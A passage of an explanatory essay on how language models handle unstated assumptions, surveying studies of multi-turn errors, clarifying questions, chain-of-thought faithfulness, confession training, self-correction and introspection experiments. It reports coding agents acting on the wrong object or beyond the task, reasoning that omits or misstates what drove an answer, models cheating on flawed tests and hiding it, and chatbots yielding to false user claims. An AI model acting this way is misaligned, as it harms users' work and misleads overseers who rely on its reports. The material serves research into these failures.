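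Scores were 39% lower on average than when the models received the whole instruction at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, dropped from 97% to 68% on programming problems and from 97% to 44% on database queries. The rewording explains little of the drop, because models that got all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their original score. Early wrong answers didn't directly lower scores either, since a model could try again after each message and the conversation counted as a success if any attempt was right.

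The best evidence that early guesses persist comes from a variation in which the user's last message repeated every detail. The table gives GPT-4o's average score on four of the six tasks.

| How GPT-4o received the details | Score |
|---|---|
| All the pieces in one message, with no earlier conversation | 90.9% |
| One piece at a time, then all of them again at the end | 76.6% |
| One piece at a time | 59.1% |

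In the first two cases the model had the same information when it gave its final answer, so the 14-point difference must come from the earlier conversation, which included the model's own premature answers. Some of the difference may come from the distraction of a longer text. But Laban and Hayashi found that models offered complete solutions before they had enough information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and later relied too heavily on those attempts. A user whose conversation has gone wrong may therefore do better to start a new one with all the details in the first message.

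Reasoning models did no better. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 wrote responses that were 33% longer than those of the other models, and longer responses tended to contain more assumptions. The models also became much less predictable. Scores in a model's best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between its best and worst runs on the same problem more than doubled. This fits the idea that success depended on whether an early guess happened to be right.

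Real users rarely give only one fact per message, but in a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, even splitting an instruction into two messages caused the problem.

### Coding agents that guess instead of asking

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands and edit files. When an agent guesses what the user meant, it may act on the guess before anyone sees it. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch of a project or restarting a service, based on real incidents and documented software behaviour. They wrote each task in 32 ways, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action, how clearly it identified the object, and how much damage a mistake would do. The agents worked in isolated copies of the systems without human approval, and a program compared each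 system before and after the agent's work.

| Agent software and model | Did only what the user intended | Acted on the wrong thing or too broadly | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
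| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

The agent therefore went beyond what the user wanted in 27% to 46% of all runs. The paper's abstract gives 55.8% to 67.8% because it leaves out runs in which the agent did nothing.

Most violations came from unclear descriptions of the object. Among runs in which the agent acted, it acted on a wrong object in 9.6% when the instruction named the object uniquely, and in 75.1% when the description was vaguest, such as "the old one" where several things matched. Some violations didn't come from a gap in the instruction, since even with a uniquely named object, the agent did more than the task required in 31% of these runs.

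Agents acted about as often when the possible damage was high (64.0% of versions) as when it was low (65.5%). They asked more questions as the object became less clear, but not consistently more as the stakes rose. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear object, unlike danger alone, gives an agent something specific to ask about.

Stakes should matter even to an agent that is fairly sure of its guess. If p is the probability that the guess is right, L the cost of a mistake and k the cost of asking, the agent should ask when

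(1 − p) × L > k

Suppose an agent is 95% sure which branch the user meant, and asking would take the user one minute. If a wrong guess would take ten minutes to undo, guessing loses half a minute on average, so the agent should go ahead. If a wrong guess would destroy a week's work, or 2,400 minutes, guessing loses two hours on average, so the agent should ask.

Agents that asked more questions did not act more safely. Claude Code with Haiku asked a question in 44.5% of its runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%, yet about 56% of each agent's actions overstepped. If Haiku had saved its questions for the cases it would get wrong, its remaining actions should have been safer. The comparison is loose because the models differ in other ways, but it suggests that these agents were not very good at telling which of their guesses needed checking.

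How often a model asks the user questions also depends on the software it runs in. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, perhaps because Codex has a built-in way to do so. Most of the models tested were small and cheap, so the rates may not hold for the most capable agents.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, tested what happens when stronger models do ask questions. They based 100 tasks on software jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that had each paid at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client with no limit on how long it could ask, and then built the software without further contact.

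GPT-5.6 Luna passed all the tests on 6 of the 100 tasks when it couldn't ask questions, 49 after asking questions, and 75 when it had the complete requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, a model from China's Z.ai, the figures were 5, 39 and 71. Asking questions closed more than half of the gap between incomplete and complete requirements for both models. Some of the gain probably came from learning details such as input and output formats, which the tests required but no agent could have been expected to guess. GPT-6 Astra did best after asking questions, passing 67 tasks.

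The agents were instructed to seek clarification, so SWE-Clar measures how well they ask questions and use the answers, not whether they would have noticed the gaps unprompted. Models still incorrectly described between 2.8% and 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

### Does the written reasoning reveal what the answer relied on?

If a model is going to guess, it can at least tell the user. A chain of thought looks like the natural place to find such guesses, provided that it includes what the answer depends on. The usual way to check this is a hint experiment, which has four steps:

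1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a cue added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Find the cases in which the model switched to the option that the cue suggested.
4. Read the reasoning in those cases and count how often it mentions the cue.

The experimenter has to allow for answers that switch by chance. Suppose 50 answers switch to the suggested option, but 10 would have done so if the experimenter had asked again without the cue. The cue then accounts for about 40 switches. If the reasoning mentions the cue in 12 of them, the disclosure rate is 30%.

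The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, the prompt contained worked examples whose right answer was always (A). Models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it, but almost never mentioned the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, repeated the test on models that reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 each mentioned hints in fewer than half of the cases in which they used them, though R1 did so more often than Claude.

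A model that doesn't mention an influence on its answer may have only left it out, or may have given a false explanation in its place. Suppose a user remarks that her uncle dates the Aldern road bridge to 1931, and the chatbot changes its answer to 1931. Its reasoning might simply omit the uncle, or it might claim that the chatbot worked out the date from the style of the ironwork. The false claim is worse because it makes the answer seem better supported than it is, but a count of mentions treats both cases alike. Experimenters can distinguish them by testing the stated reason. If the chatbot still answers 1931 when the description of the ironwork changes, but not when the uncle's remark is removed, its answer didn't depend on the ironwork.

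METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, raised another objection in 2025. A model can use a simple hint without any reasoning, so the hint's absence from the chain of thought may be weak evidence about harder problems. When METR made the hints complicated enough that a model had to work through them, the chain of thought almost always showed it doing so. On this view, a chain of thought is much more informative about influences that take several steps to use than about those that need no reasoning. Many added assumptions need none, such as taking "the bridge" to mean the road bridge.

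Models can also do a fair amount of processing that doesn't appear in the text. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes tests with filler tokens, meaningless padding that gives a model room to compute. With filler tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 62% to 92% on one task and from 66% to 73% on multiplication. GPT-5.2 gained three points on the first and lost two on the second, so the ability varies between models. The figures for both models may be somewhat off because the cleanest version of the test requires fixing the start of a response, which their developers don't let outsiders do. The results show that even an honest chain of thought can be an incomplete record, although the tests used filler tokens rather than hints and do not show that models hide assumptions.

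A model's description of its finished work can also be incomplete. In one SWE-Clar task, a model explained how its software should filter a list but left out what should happen when nothing matched. Its code handled that case correctly, but a client who read only the explanation could not have checked this.

Even when a model mentions an assumption in its reasoning, someone who sees only the final answer may never learn of it, as with the unreported doubts that Sathyanathan and colleagues found.

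### Training models to confess

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate "confession" after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the model was supposed to follow, whether it followed them, and any shortcuts or uncertainties.

Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a programming test can therefore admit it without losing the reward it gained by cheating. If a single reward covered both the answer and the confession, the model might learn to hide the cheating.

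The researchers tested the model in situations designed to elicit bad behaviour, such as inventing facts or exploiting a flawed test. When the model misbehaved, it often reported this in the confession even though it had concealed it in its answer. Training made the confessions modestly more honest.

The method addresses whether models disclose the assumptions they add, but not whether they notice them. The Aldern chatbot could confess that it had picked the road bridge only if it had registered that there was a choice. A confession also comes after the answer, and by then a coding agent may have deleted the wrong branch. Stating a risky assumption before acting on it would be more useful, and a model in effect does this when it asks a clarifying question.

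### Can models correct their own answers?

Asking a model to check its answer sounds harmless, but the check can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Let a be the model's accuracy before the review, s the share of its right answers that the review spoils, and f the share of its wrong answers that the review fixes. The accuracy afterwards is

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f

so the review helps only if (1 − a)f is greater than a × s. For a model that is right 90% of the time, each percentage point of spoiled right answers has to be offset by nine points of repaired wrong ones. If the review spoils 5% of the right answers, it must fix more than 45% of the errors just to break even.

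Early models failed to correct their own reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to review and improve their answers to reasoning problems. Without outside feedback, the answers got worse on average. Some earlier reports of success had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This keeps the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, but it only works when the answer is already known.

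A model may miss an error because it can't recognize it, or because the error is its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Ken Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same mistake either in the user's message or in text that the model takes to be the start of its own response. The main comparison used open models without reasoning training, and they corrected the mistake much more often when it came from the user. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the difference, so the models evidently could find these errors but didn't start looking for them on their own.

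Reasoning models often recheck their work and change approach in their chains of thought without being asked, and Liu and colleagues report that these habits contribute to their higher accuracy. But the survey also cites work in which reasoning models reinforced errors by reflecting on them badly. Some repeated the same flawed step, and others gave a final answer that contradicted their reasoning. So some models can now correct themselves without help, but a longer review doesn't guarantee a better answer.

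Added assumptions are particularly hard to catch in this way, because an answer can be consistent with a wrong guess. Suppose a user asks how much sealant the deck of a small bridge needs. An old drawing lists the deck as 60 by 12, with no unit, and a litre of sealant covers 4 square metres. The model assumes the dimensions are in metres, miscalculates 60 × 12 as 620, divides by 4 and recommends 155 litres.

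When the model re-reads this, it can find the slip from the numbers on the page: 60 times 12 is 720, so the answer should be 180 litres. But the drawing is in feet. The deck measures about 67 square metres and needs about 17 litres, so the corrected answer is still more than ten times too high, and further from the truth than the original. Re-reading won't expose this mistake unless the model asks what supports the unit, because every step follows from the choice of metres, and 12 metres and 12 feet are both believable widths for a small bridge. The model can confirm the unit only by checking the drawing's legend or asking the user.

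### Correction and giving way

Models also revise their answers when a user objects, but they may be giving in without having found an error. The HAUNT audit from the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) can expose this because it pressures models about statements they have already judged. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* reports that the researchers asked five chatbots more than 40,000 questions about 1,000 popular films and 1,000 popular novels.

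None of the chatbots was fully consistent about its own true and false statements even before the pressure began. Under pressure, Gemini and DeepSeek accepted and repeated falsehoods nearly half the time. ChatGPT and Grok did so less often, and Claude least often. The newest version of a model was not always the most resistant.

In one nudge, the user asked about "the scene with the Hitler reference" in a series of films, most of which have no such scene. The chatbots claimed far more of these references than exist, and a second nudge increased their agreement by 28%. They often combined accurate facts about Hitler with invented scenes involving the film's characters, adding new assumptions to support the user's false one.

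*What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025) explains that HAUNT needs no answer key because it compares each model only with itself. This makes the test easy to repeat with new films and books, but a model also gets credit for sticking to a verdict that was wrong from the start. The nudges all push towards statements that the model has labelled as lies, so the test measures how often pressure makes a model abandon a right answer, not how often an objection leads it to correct a wrong one. A model that never changed its verdicts would get a perfect score. A fuller test would challenge both right and wrong answers, sometimes with evidence and sometimes with mere insistence, and check whether the evidence made the difference.

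How readily a model should accept a user's correction also depends on the assumption. If the user replies "I meant the railway bridge", the Aldern chatbot should switch at once, because users know best what they meant. But if the user insists that the repair failed, the chatbot should ask how they know.

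## Can models observe their own internal states and learned tendencies?

Suppose a user asks the Aldern chatbot whether it relies too much on newspapers, and it says yes. The answer may be true even if the model did not examine its internal states to produce it. Its training text probably contained complaints that chatbots trust news sites, and it had already cited two newspaper stories in the conversation. Anyone who had read the same material could have given the same answer. A self-report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who cannot see inside the model, so a good experiment includes such an observer for comparison.

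### Why a self-report needs a control

People's reports about themselves can mislead in the same way. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their own experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. In other experiments, outsiders who only heard about the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour using common ideas about what influences a choice, which outsiders share. Similarly, language models in hint experiments often fail to mention the cue that changed their answer.

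Comșa and Shanahan give the example of a model that inferred its own temperature, but *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) found that models judged their own temperature no better than a different model that read the same text. The models wrote a "crazy" or a "factual" sentence and then judged their temperature. They generally answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting.

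Song and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition. A process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about internal states than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with a copy of the model and enough computing power could recover almost anything about it.

Even a test built from a model's activations can fail this comparison. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between a fact that a model remembers, such as Paris being the capital of France, and a contrary claim in the prompt, such as Rome being the capital. They sorted cases into three categories by how strongly the activations expressed an answer, and models could predict the category of new cases after seeing examples. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier that saw only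 numerical representations of two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome". It was right 50% to 57% of the time, compared with 42% to 54% for the models, so the models' success may not show that they monitor their own learned assumptions. Singh and colleagues suspect that simple properties of the names, such as how often they occur in text, explain much of the result.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

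The outside observer can also be another language model. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict properties of its own responses, and trained a second model on the first one's behaviour. The first model still predicted its own responses better than the second did. If the Aldern chatbot correctly predicted whether it would cite a newspaper in 80 of 100 new cases, and a model trained on its record did so in only 70, the difference would suggest that the chatbot had some information that was not in its record.

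The gap may have a cause other than introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models can differ in their training data and built-in leanings, which may let a model predict itself better than another model can. The fairest comparison would be with a near-copy of the model that has almost the same knowledge. The same paper found no sign that some fairly small models could introspect about their knowledge of language, so self-prediction after special training may not reflect a general ability.

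Even a real advantage in predicting its own behavior may come from simulation. A model asked whether it would cite a newspaper could internally work out its reply, then check whether that reply cites one. Singh and colleagues accept that this would give the model privileged access, since an observer can't recover the simulated reply from the prompt. But simulation would only let the model predict its answer, such as 1931 for the date of the road bridge, without showing where the date came from or whether it is right.

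### Reporting tendencies that nobody described

A learned assumption often shows up as a tendency across many answers, such as treating newspapers as reliable. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can describe such tendencies. They fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways, such as making risky choices or writing insecure code, without describing the behaviour to them. When asked about themselves, the models could describe it, with answers such as "The code I write is insecure".

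A model that describes a tendency it learned through fine-tuning is more impressive than one that calls itself a transformer because developers trained it to, but its description may still involve little self-observation. Bozoukov and colleagues (2025) found that a single vector specific to the behaviour can capture the effect. Perhaps fine-tuning on risky choices makes the concept of risk more prominent throughout the network, so that it shapes both the choices and the self-description. The description would then be accurate without depending on the tendency. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this problem causal bypassing, where an intervention causes a correct report by a route that does not pass through the state being reported.

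Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) used a more demanding test, which Singh and colleagues call the most carefully controlled positive result in this field. It had several stages:

1. The researchers invented 100 people, each choosing between two options of some kind, such as flats or refrigerators. Five numerical attributes described each option.
2. For each person, they drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices that followed those weights. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data.
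3. They checked from new choices that the models had learned the weights.
4. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute.

The weights the two models reported had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. For the original models, which had not learned the weights, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense could not explain the result. The models also could not have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because those were in other conversations. A correlation of 0.54 still leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained. Further training on examples of accurate self-reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 for kinds of choices that those examples did not cover.

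An observer could also estimate the weights by watching enough of the model's choices, which is how the researchers measured them. So the model has privileged access only relative to someone who can't run that many trials. Fine-tuning might also have stored a fact about the model's preferences alongside the preferences themselves. The model would then be recalling that fact, much as it recalls the capital of France, rather than observing a decision as it makes it.

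Recall of this kind could be enough for learned assumptions. A user who wants to know how much weight the Aldern chatbot gives to newspapers does not mind whether it recalls the answer or observes its own decision process. The larger difficulty is that these tendencies were new, narrow and consistent in the training examples, whereas a habit picked up in pretraining comes from a vast number of texts that disagree with one another and may affect answers on almost any subject. Such a habit might be much harder to report, or easier if the training text also discusses it.

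Plunkett and colleagues found that their models also reported the weights they already used in areas that no fine-tuning had touched. These reports correlated with the real weights at 0.46 and 0.40 before training in self-report, and at 0.71 and 0.70 after it. But these weights were not random, so an outsider might have guessed some of them. For example, most models presumably favour the cheaper of two otherwise identical flats.

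### Injecting a concept

Tendencies last, and a report of one may come from memory. To test whether a model can report what is happening inside it at a given moment, an experimenter can change its activations and see whether the report changes too. Lindsey calls his version of this concept injection. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about" some word, such as bread, and record its activations at one layer just before it replies.
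2. Do the same for many other words and subtract the average. The difference is a vector v that represents bread in particular.
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in some trials.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. In some trials, add the vector to the activations while the model processes the question and writes its reply.

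If h is the list of activations at the chosen layer, the injection replaces it with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. The text that the model reads is the same whether or not there is an injection, so an observer who saw only the prompt could not tell the trials apart. The design therefore gives the model a chance to show privileged access, which questions about temperature do not.

Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, by injecting the concepts for fifty words into their activations. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, and then named the right concept. The order matters because a model that had already started writing about bread could detect the injection from its own odd text. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds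 of the way through the network. None of the nine models reported an injected thought in any of 100 trials without an injection.

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, but among the other models success did not closely follow general ability. Base models, which have had no post-training, raised so many false alarms that they did no better than chance. Weak injections often went unnoticed, and very strong ones made the model incoherent. Sometimes the model reported no injected thought even though the concept affected its wording. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it reported none but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

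The question also gave the model a strong clue about what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 injections with Opus 4.1 produced replies that suggested real awareness of the concept. Some descriptions in successful replies, such as a thought feeling "overly intense", may be invented, because the experiment can check only whether there was a thought and what it was about.

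Lindsey found no increase in yes answers when he injected the vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, which suggests that the vectors don't simply make a model more likely to answer yes. In another check, he invited the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it could mention bread without claiming a detection. Opus 4.1 still succeeded 18% of the time.

### Detecting a change without knowing its content

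Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. The models gave no false alarms in a few dozen control trials. Among usable responses, Qwen detected 4% to 54% of injections and Llama detected 4% to 32%, depending on the layer. But neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of cases at any layer.

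The models' wrong guesses had little to do with the concepts the experimenters had injected. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. The other wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If a model could partly detect the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "cake" for "bread".

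Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is unusual and then find a name for it by other means. Three further results support this:

- They made the injected word appear as the model's own earlier reply, in place of "Ok". At one layer, this raised Qwen's correct identifications from 6% to 24%. Detection improved much less, by at most 11 percentage points at any layer.
- They stopped the injection before the model began to reply. Detection hardly changed, but at the middle and later layers the model mentioned the concept much less often.
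- Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while right ones came later, at about 43 words for one layer. Continued injection apparently pushed the model towards the concept until it mentioned it.

They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which, on their reading, people do sense that something has happened and then make up an explanation for it.

Part of the detection may reflect a bias. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where it distinguished the two, a strong injection led it to claim in 29% of usable responses that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still find evidence of introspection, because Qwen reported its own injections more often than it made any of these other claims. But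 the raw detection rate overstates the introspection.

The models may keep more information about the concept than their guesses reveal. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's later answers carried 0.61 bits of information about which concept it was, and 1.05 bits when the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Perfect identification among nine equally likely concepts would be log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Lederman and Mahowald respond that an injection may continue to affect a model's words without the model recognizing it. This is a real possibility, since injecting "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely even without such recognition.

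Reading the same document raised the model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% and its false alarm rate by only 0.6 percentage points. The model had a usable signal before it read the document, but its answers almost never reflected that signal.

### Injection or a strange prompt?

A model that detects something unusual may still be unable to tell whether the anomaly is in its activations or in the text it has just read. Lindsey's trials can't separate these possibilities because they include only injections and ordinary prompts, so "someone altered my activations" and "something is odd here" are true in the same trials.

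Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", in which they left the activations unchanged but began the prompt with about twenty lines telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and must mention it constantly. In one version of the test, the model could answer only that a thought had been injected or that none had. Four open-weight models often classified the manipulated prompts as injections. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 11% of trials with a real injection and 49% of trials with a manipulated prompt. A fifth model, Qwen2.5-72B, almost never reported an injection.

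A choice between only two answers is a little unfair, because twenty lines about sushi in the prompt could reasonably count as a thought someone has put into the model's mind. The second version therefore added "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B with one wording of the question.

| What the experimenters did | Model answered "nothing" | Model answered "injection" | Model answered "prompt manipulation" |
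|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

The model detected most injections but classified nearly half of those it detected as prompt manipulation. When it reported an intervention of either kind, it chose injection more often if there had been one (52% of the time) than if the prompt was the cause (38%). Results varied widely between concepts, and with another wording the model did no better than chance. Singh and colleagues conclude that success in Lindsey's original test doesn't show that a model is tracking its activations in particular.

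Two features of the study limit how widely its conclusion applies. Singh and colleagues had no access to the activations of Claude models, so nobody knows how Opus 4.1 would do with three options. They also used the layer where each model detected injections most accurately, which for Llama 3.1 70B was layer 2 of about 80. Activations that early are still close to the input words, so an injection there may be unusually similar to a change in the text. Lindsey's injections worked best two-thirds of the way through the network, where an injection might be easier to tell apart from a change in the text.

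### How much should introspection require?

Singh and colleagues would not consider passing the three-option test sufficient either, because they also require second-order computation, in which the network bases its report on a representation of its own state as a state. They give the example of a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could detect injections reliably, and its output would depend on the internal state, but it would not be reflecting on that state.

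They concede that they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. They do suggest what would strengthen the case:

- The signal should respond to the full range of conditions it supposedly represents. A signal for "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality.
- Other parts of the network should use it as information about the model's processing, for example to hedge an answer.
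- It should follow the condition itself and not a cue that usually accompanies it. If the condition is an injection, experimenters can try large activations without an injection and injections that leave the size unchanged.

A functional definition of introspection is less demanding, and a sophisticated alarm could meet it. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) adopt Lindsey's four conditions and reject the idea that introspection and anomaly detection are mutually exclusive. They count detecting an internal change as introspective access if the report depends on the change through a route inside the network and does more than put the change into words.

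Both sides could accept the same experimental results, so the choice of definition depends on what we want to know. Anyone asking whether models have something like a human inner sense has reason to require second-order computation. For examining assumptions, the second suggestion on the list matters most. A signal that something is wrong, whatever philosophers call it, helps the Aldern chatbot only if it makes the chatbot hedge or search the town archive.

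### How detection works inside the network

Experiments on the network itself can show whether detection is as simple as a rule about size. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang, Lindsey and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B has "gate" features in its later layers that by default push it to answer "No, I don't detect an injected thought". Injections activate many "evidence carrier" features in earlier layers, which each respond to particular kinds of change and suppress the gates. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar mechanism, in which familiar names switch off a default refusal.

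To test whether the gates matter, the researchers injected concepts while holding the most important gates at the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from about 40% to 10%. When the researchers forced the model to name a concept, holding the gates at those values reduced correct answers only from 58% to 46%. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's claim that detecting a change and naming it are largely separate processes.

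Macar and colleagues also tested whether some concepts merely push the model towards answering yes along a single direction in its activations. If so, swapping that component between concepts the model usually detects and concepts it usually misses should swap their detection rates. The rate for the usually detected concepts fell from 66% to 39%, but not to the 9% originally measured for the missed ones. The rest of the vector mattered about as much as that component, so the mechanism is more complicated than a single bias towards yes, though it could still only signal that something is unusual.

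Post-training appears to both create and hide this mechanism. The base version of Gemma reported injections about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. In another model, OLMo, reliable detection first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse responses. But when the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that promotes refusals, detection rose from 11% to 64% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. They suggest that training models to deny having thoughts had suppressed correct reports. A model's denial that it notices anything is therefore weak evidence that it detected nothing.

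Zou and colleagues designed a test in which a bias towards answering yes would not help. A prompt contains ten labelled words. The experimenters inject a concept at one of them or at none, and the model must name the position or answer "none". Only the first token counts, so the model can't look for clues in its own reply. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters found the right position 54%, 44% and 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions. They also named a position in 11%, 37% and 12% of trials in which nothing was injected. These results are favourable to the models because the researchers had selected the concepts that each one handled best.

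The models used two small groups of attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information between positions in a text. "Gate heads" affected whether the model reported a change, and "router heads" affected which position it named. When the researchers combined gate signals from an injection at one position with router signals from an injection at another, the models named the router's position 38% to 40% of the time and the gate's 3% to 5%. The models could not find the position when the concept's word was just written in the text, which partly answers the worry about strange prompts. But the researchers did not test an equivalent of Singh and colleagues' obsessive instructions.

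All these experiments disturb the model artificially by adding vectors, so the mechanism they reveal might do nothing in normal use. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) provides some evidence against this. The researchers trained models to report simple internal signals and found that the components that report injected signals also help to report naturally occurring ones, though the overlap was only moderate. They say their results don't settle whether models without such training have privileged access.

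Together, these studies make it hard to argue that models have no metacognition, unless metacognition is defined as requiring second-order computation. But the ability they describe is unreliable and fairly narrow, and most models show it only when asked the right question.

### Changing an internal state on purpose

Lindsey also tested whether models can control their internal states. He told them to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence. In every model he tested, the activation pattern for aquariums was stronger than when he told the model not to think about them. But a model could do this without observing its activations. The word "aquariums" in the prompt activates the concept under either instruction, and the model only has to respond differently to "think" and "don't think".

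*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can control its own activations. The design comes from neuroscience, where a volunteer watches a circle on a screen and tries to enlarge it without knowing which brain activity controls its size. The model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score from 0 to 100 that it received after each turn. A probe calculated the score from the model's activations, for instance by how positive in tone they were. Because the sentence never changed, the model could not raise its score by writing something more cheerful. It could have done so in an earlier experiment by Ji-An and colleagues that reported successful control.

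The score rewarded positive activations in some sessions, rewarded negative ones in others, and was random in the rest. If a model could use the feedback, its activations should have moved in opposite directions in the first two cases. In the main test of tone, activations became more positive in all three cases. Across four open models, three sets of sentences and several layers, Aoki and colleagues found some statistically significant effects, but they were small and inconsistent.

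This is evidence against precise control but doesn't rule it out. The probes classified only 73% of test sentences correctly on average, so the scores were a rough guide. Models with a reasoning mode were tested with it switched off. People in such experiments also need many trials to learn. Models seem able to call up a named concept, but nobody has shown that they can reliably find and adjust an internal state from a score alone.

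### From an unusual state to an unfounded belief

A model that detects an injected concept is detecting a state that doesn't fit the context, but most learned assumptions do fit. When someone asks the Aldern chatbot when the road bridge opened, its training leads it to answer 1931, and nothing about that state is unusual. A detector of unusual states should not react to it, just as it should not react to a true date. If it did react, that would be a reason to check the date, but the reaction would give no information about when the bridge opened.

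Checking an internal state can make a bad answer seem better supported. In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations earlier in the conversation, the model tended to accept the word as intended. It was apparently checking its earlier activations to decide whether it had meant to write "bread". This is a fairly sophisticated form of self-monitoring, but the activations supported the word only because Lindsey had put the concept there. A false belief learned in training could pass the same check, since the model would find that it had been about to give the false answer.

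Reports of tendencies come closer to an examination of assumptions. A model that says "The code I write is insecure" identifies a tendency and also criticizes it, which requires a standard for secure code that comes from somewhere other than its habit of writing insecure code. If the Aldern chatbot accurately reported that it gives newspapers a weight of 80 out of 100 as evidence about bridges, it would disclose a framework assumption that its users might otherwise never notice. To judge whether 80 is too high, the chatbot would have to find out how often newspapers are wrong about bridges by comparing their stories with inspection reports.

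## Does good calibration reveal an unfounded assumption?

Suppose a user asks in which month of 2019 engineers finished repairing the Aldern bridge. The chatbot takes this to mean the road bridge and answers "June", with 95% confidence. Let A be the claim that June is the right answer, and H the assumption that the user means the road bridge. The right confidence in A takes account of both possibilities:

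P(A) = P(A | H) × P(H) + P(A | not H) × P(not H)

The bar means "given". If the user means the road bridge, the chatbot has a 95% chance of being right. If the user means the railway bridge, June is right only if engineers happened to finish both repairs in the same month, which might have a 5% chance. If nothing in the conversation favours either bridge, P(H) is 0.5, and the right confidence is

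0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.50

A model that always assumes H reports a 95% probability for A. This is the correct value of P(A | H), but the user will read it as P(A).

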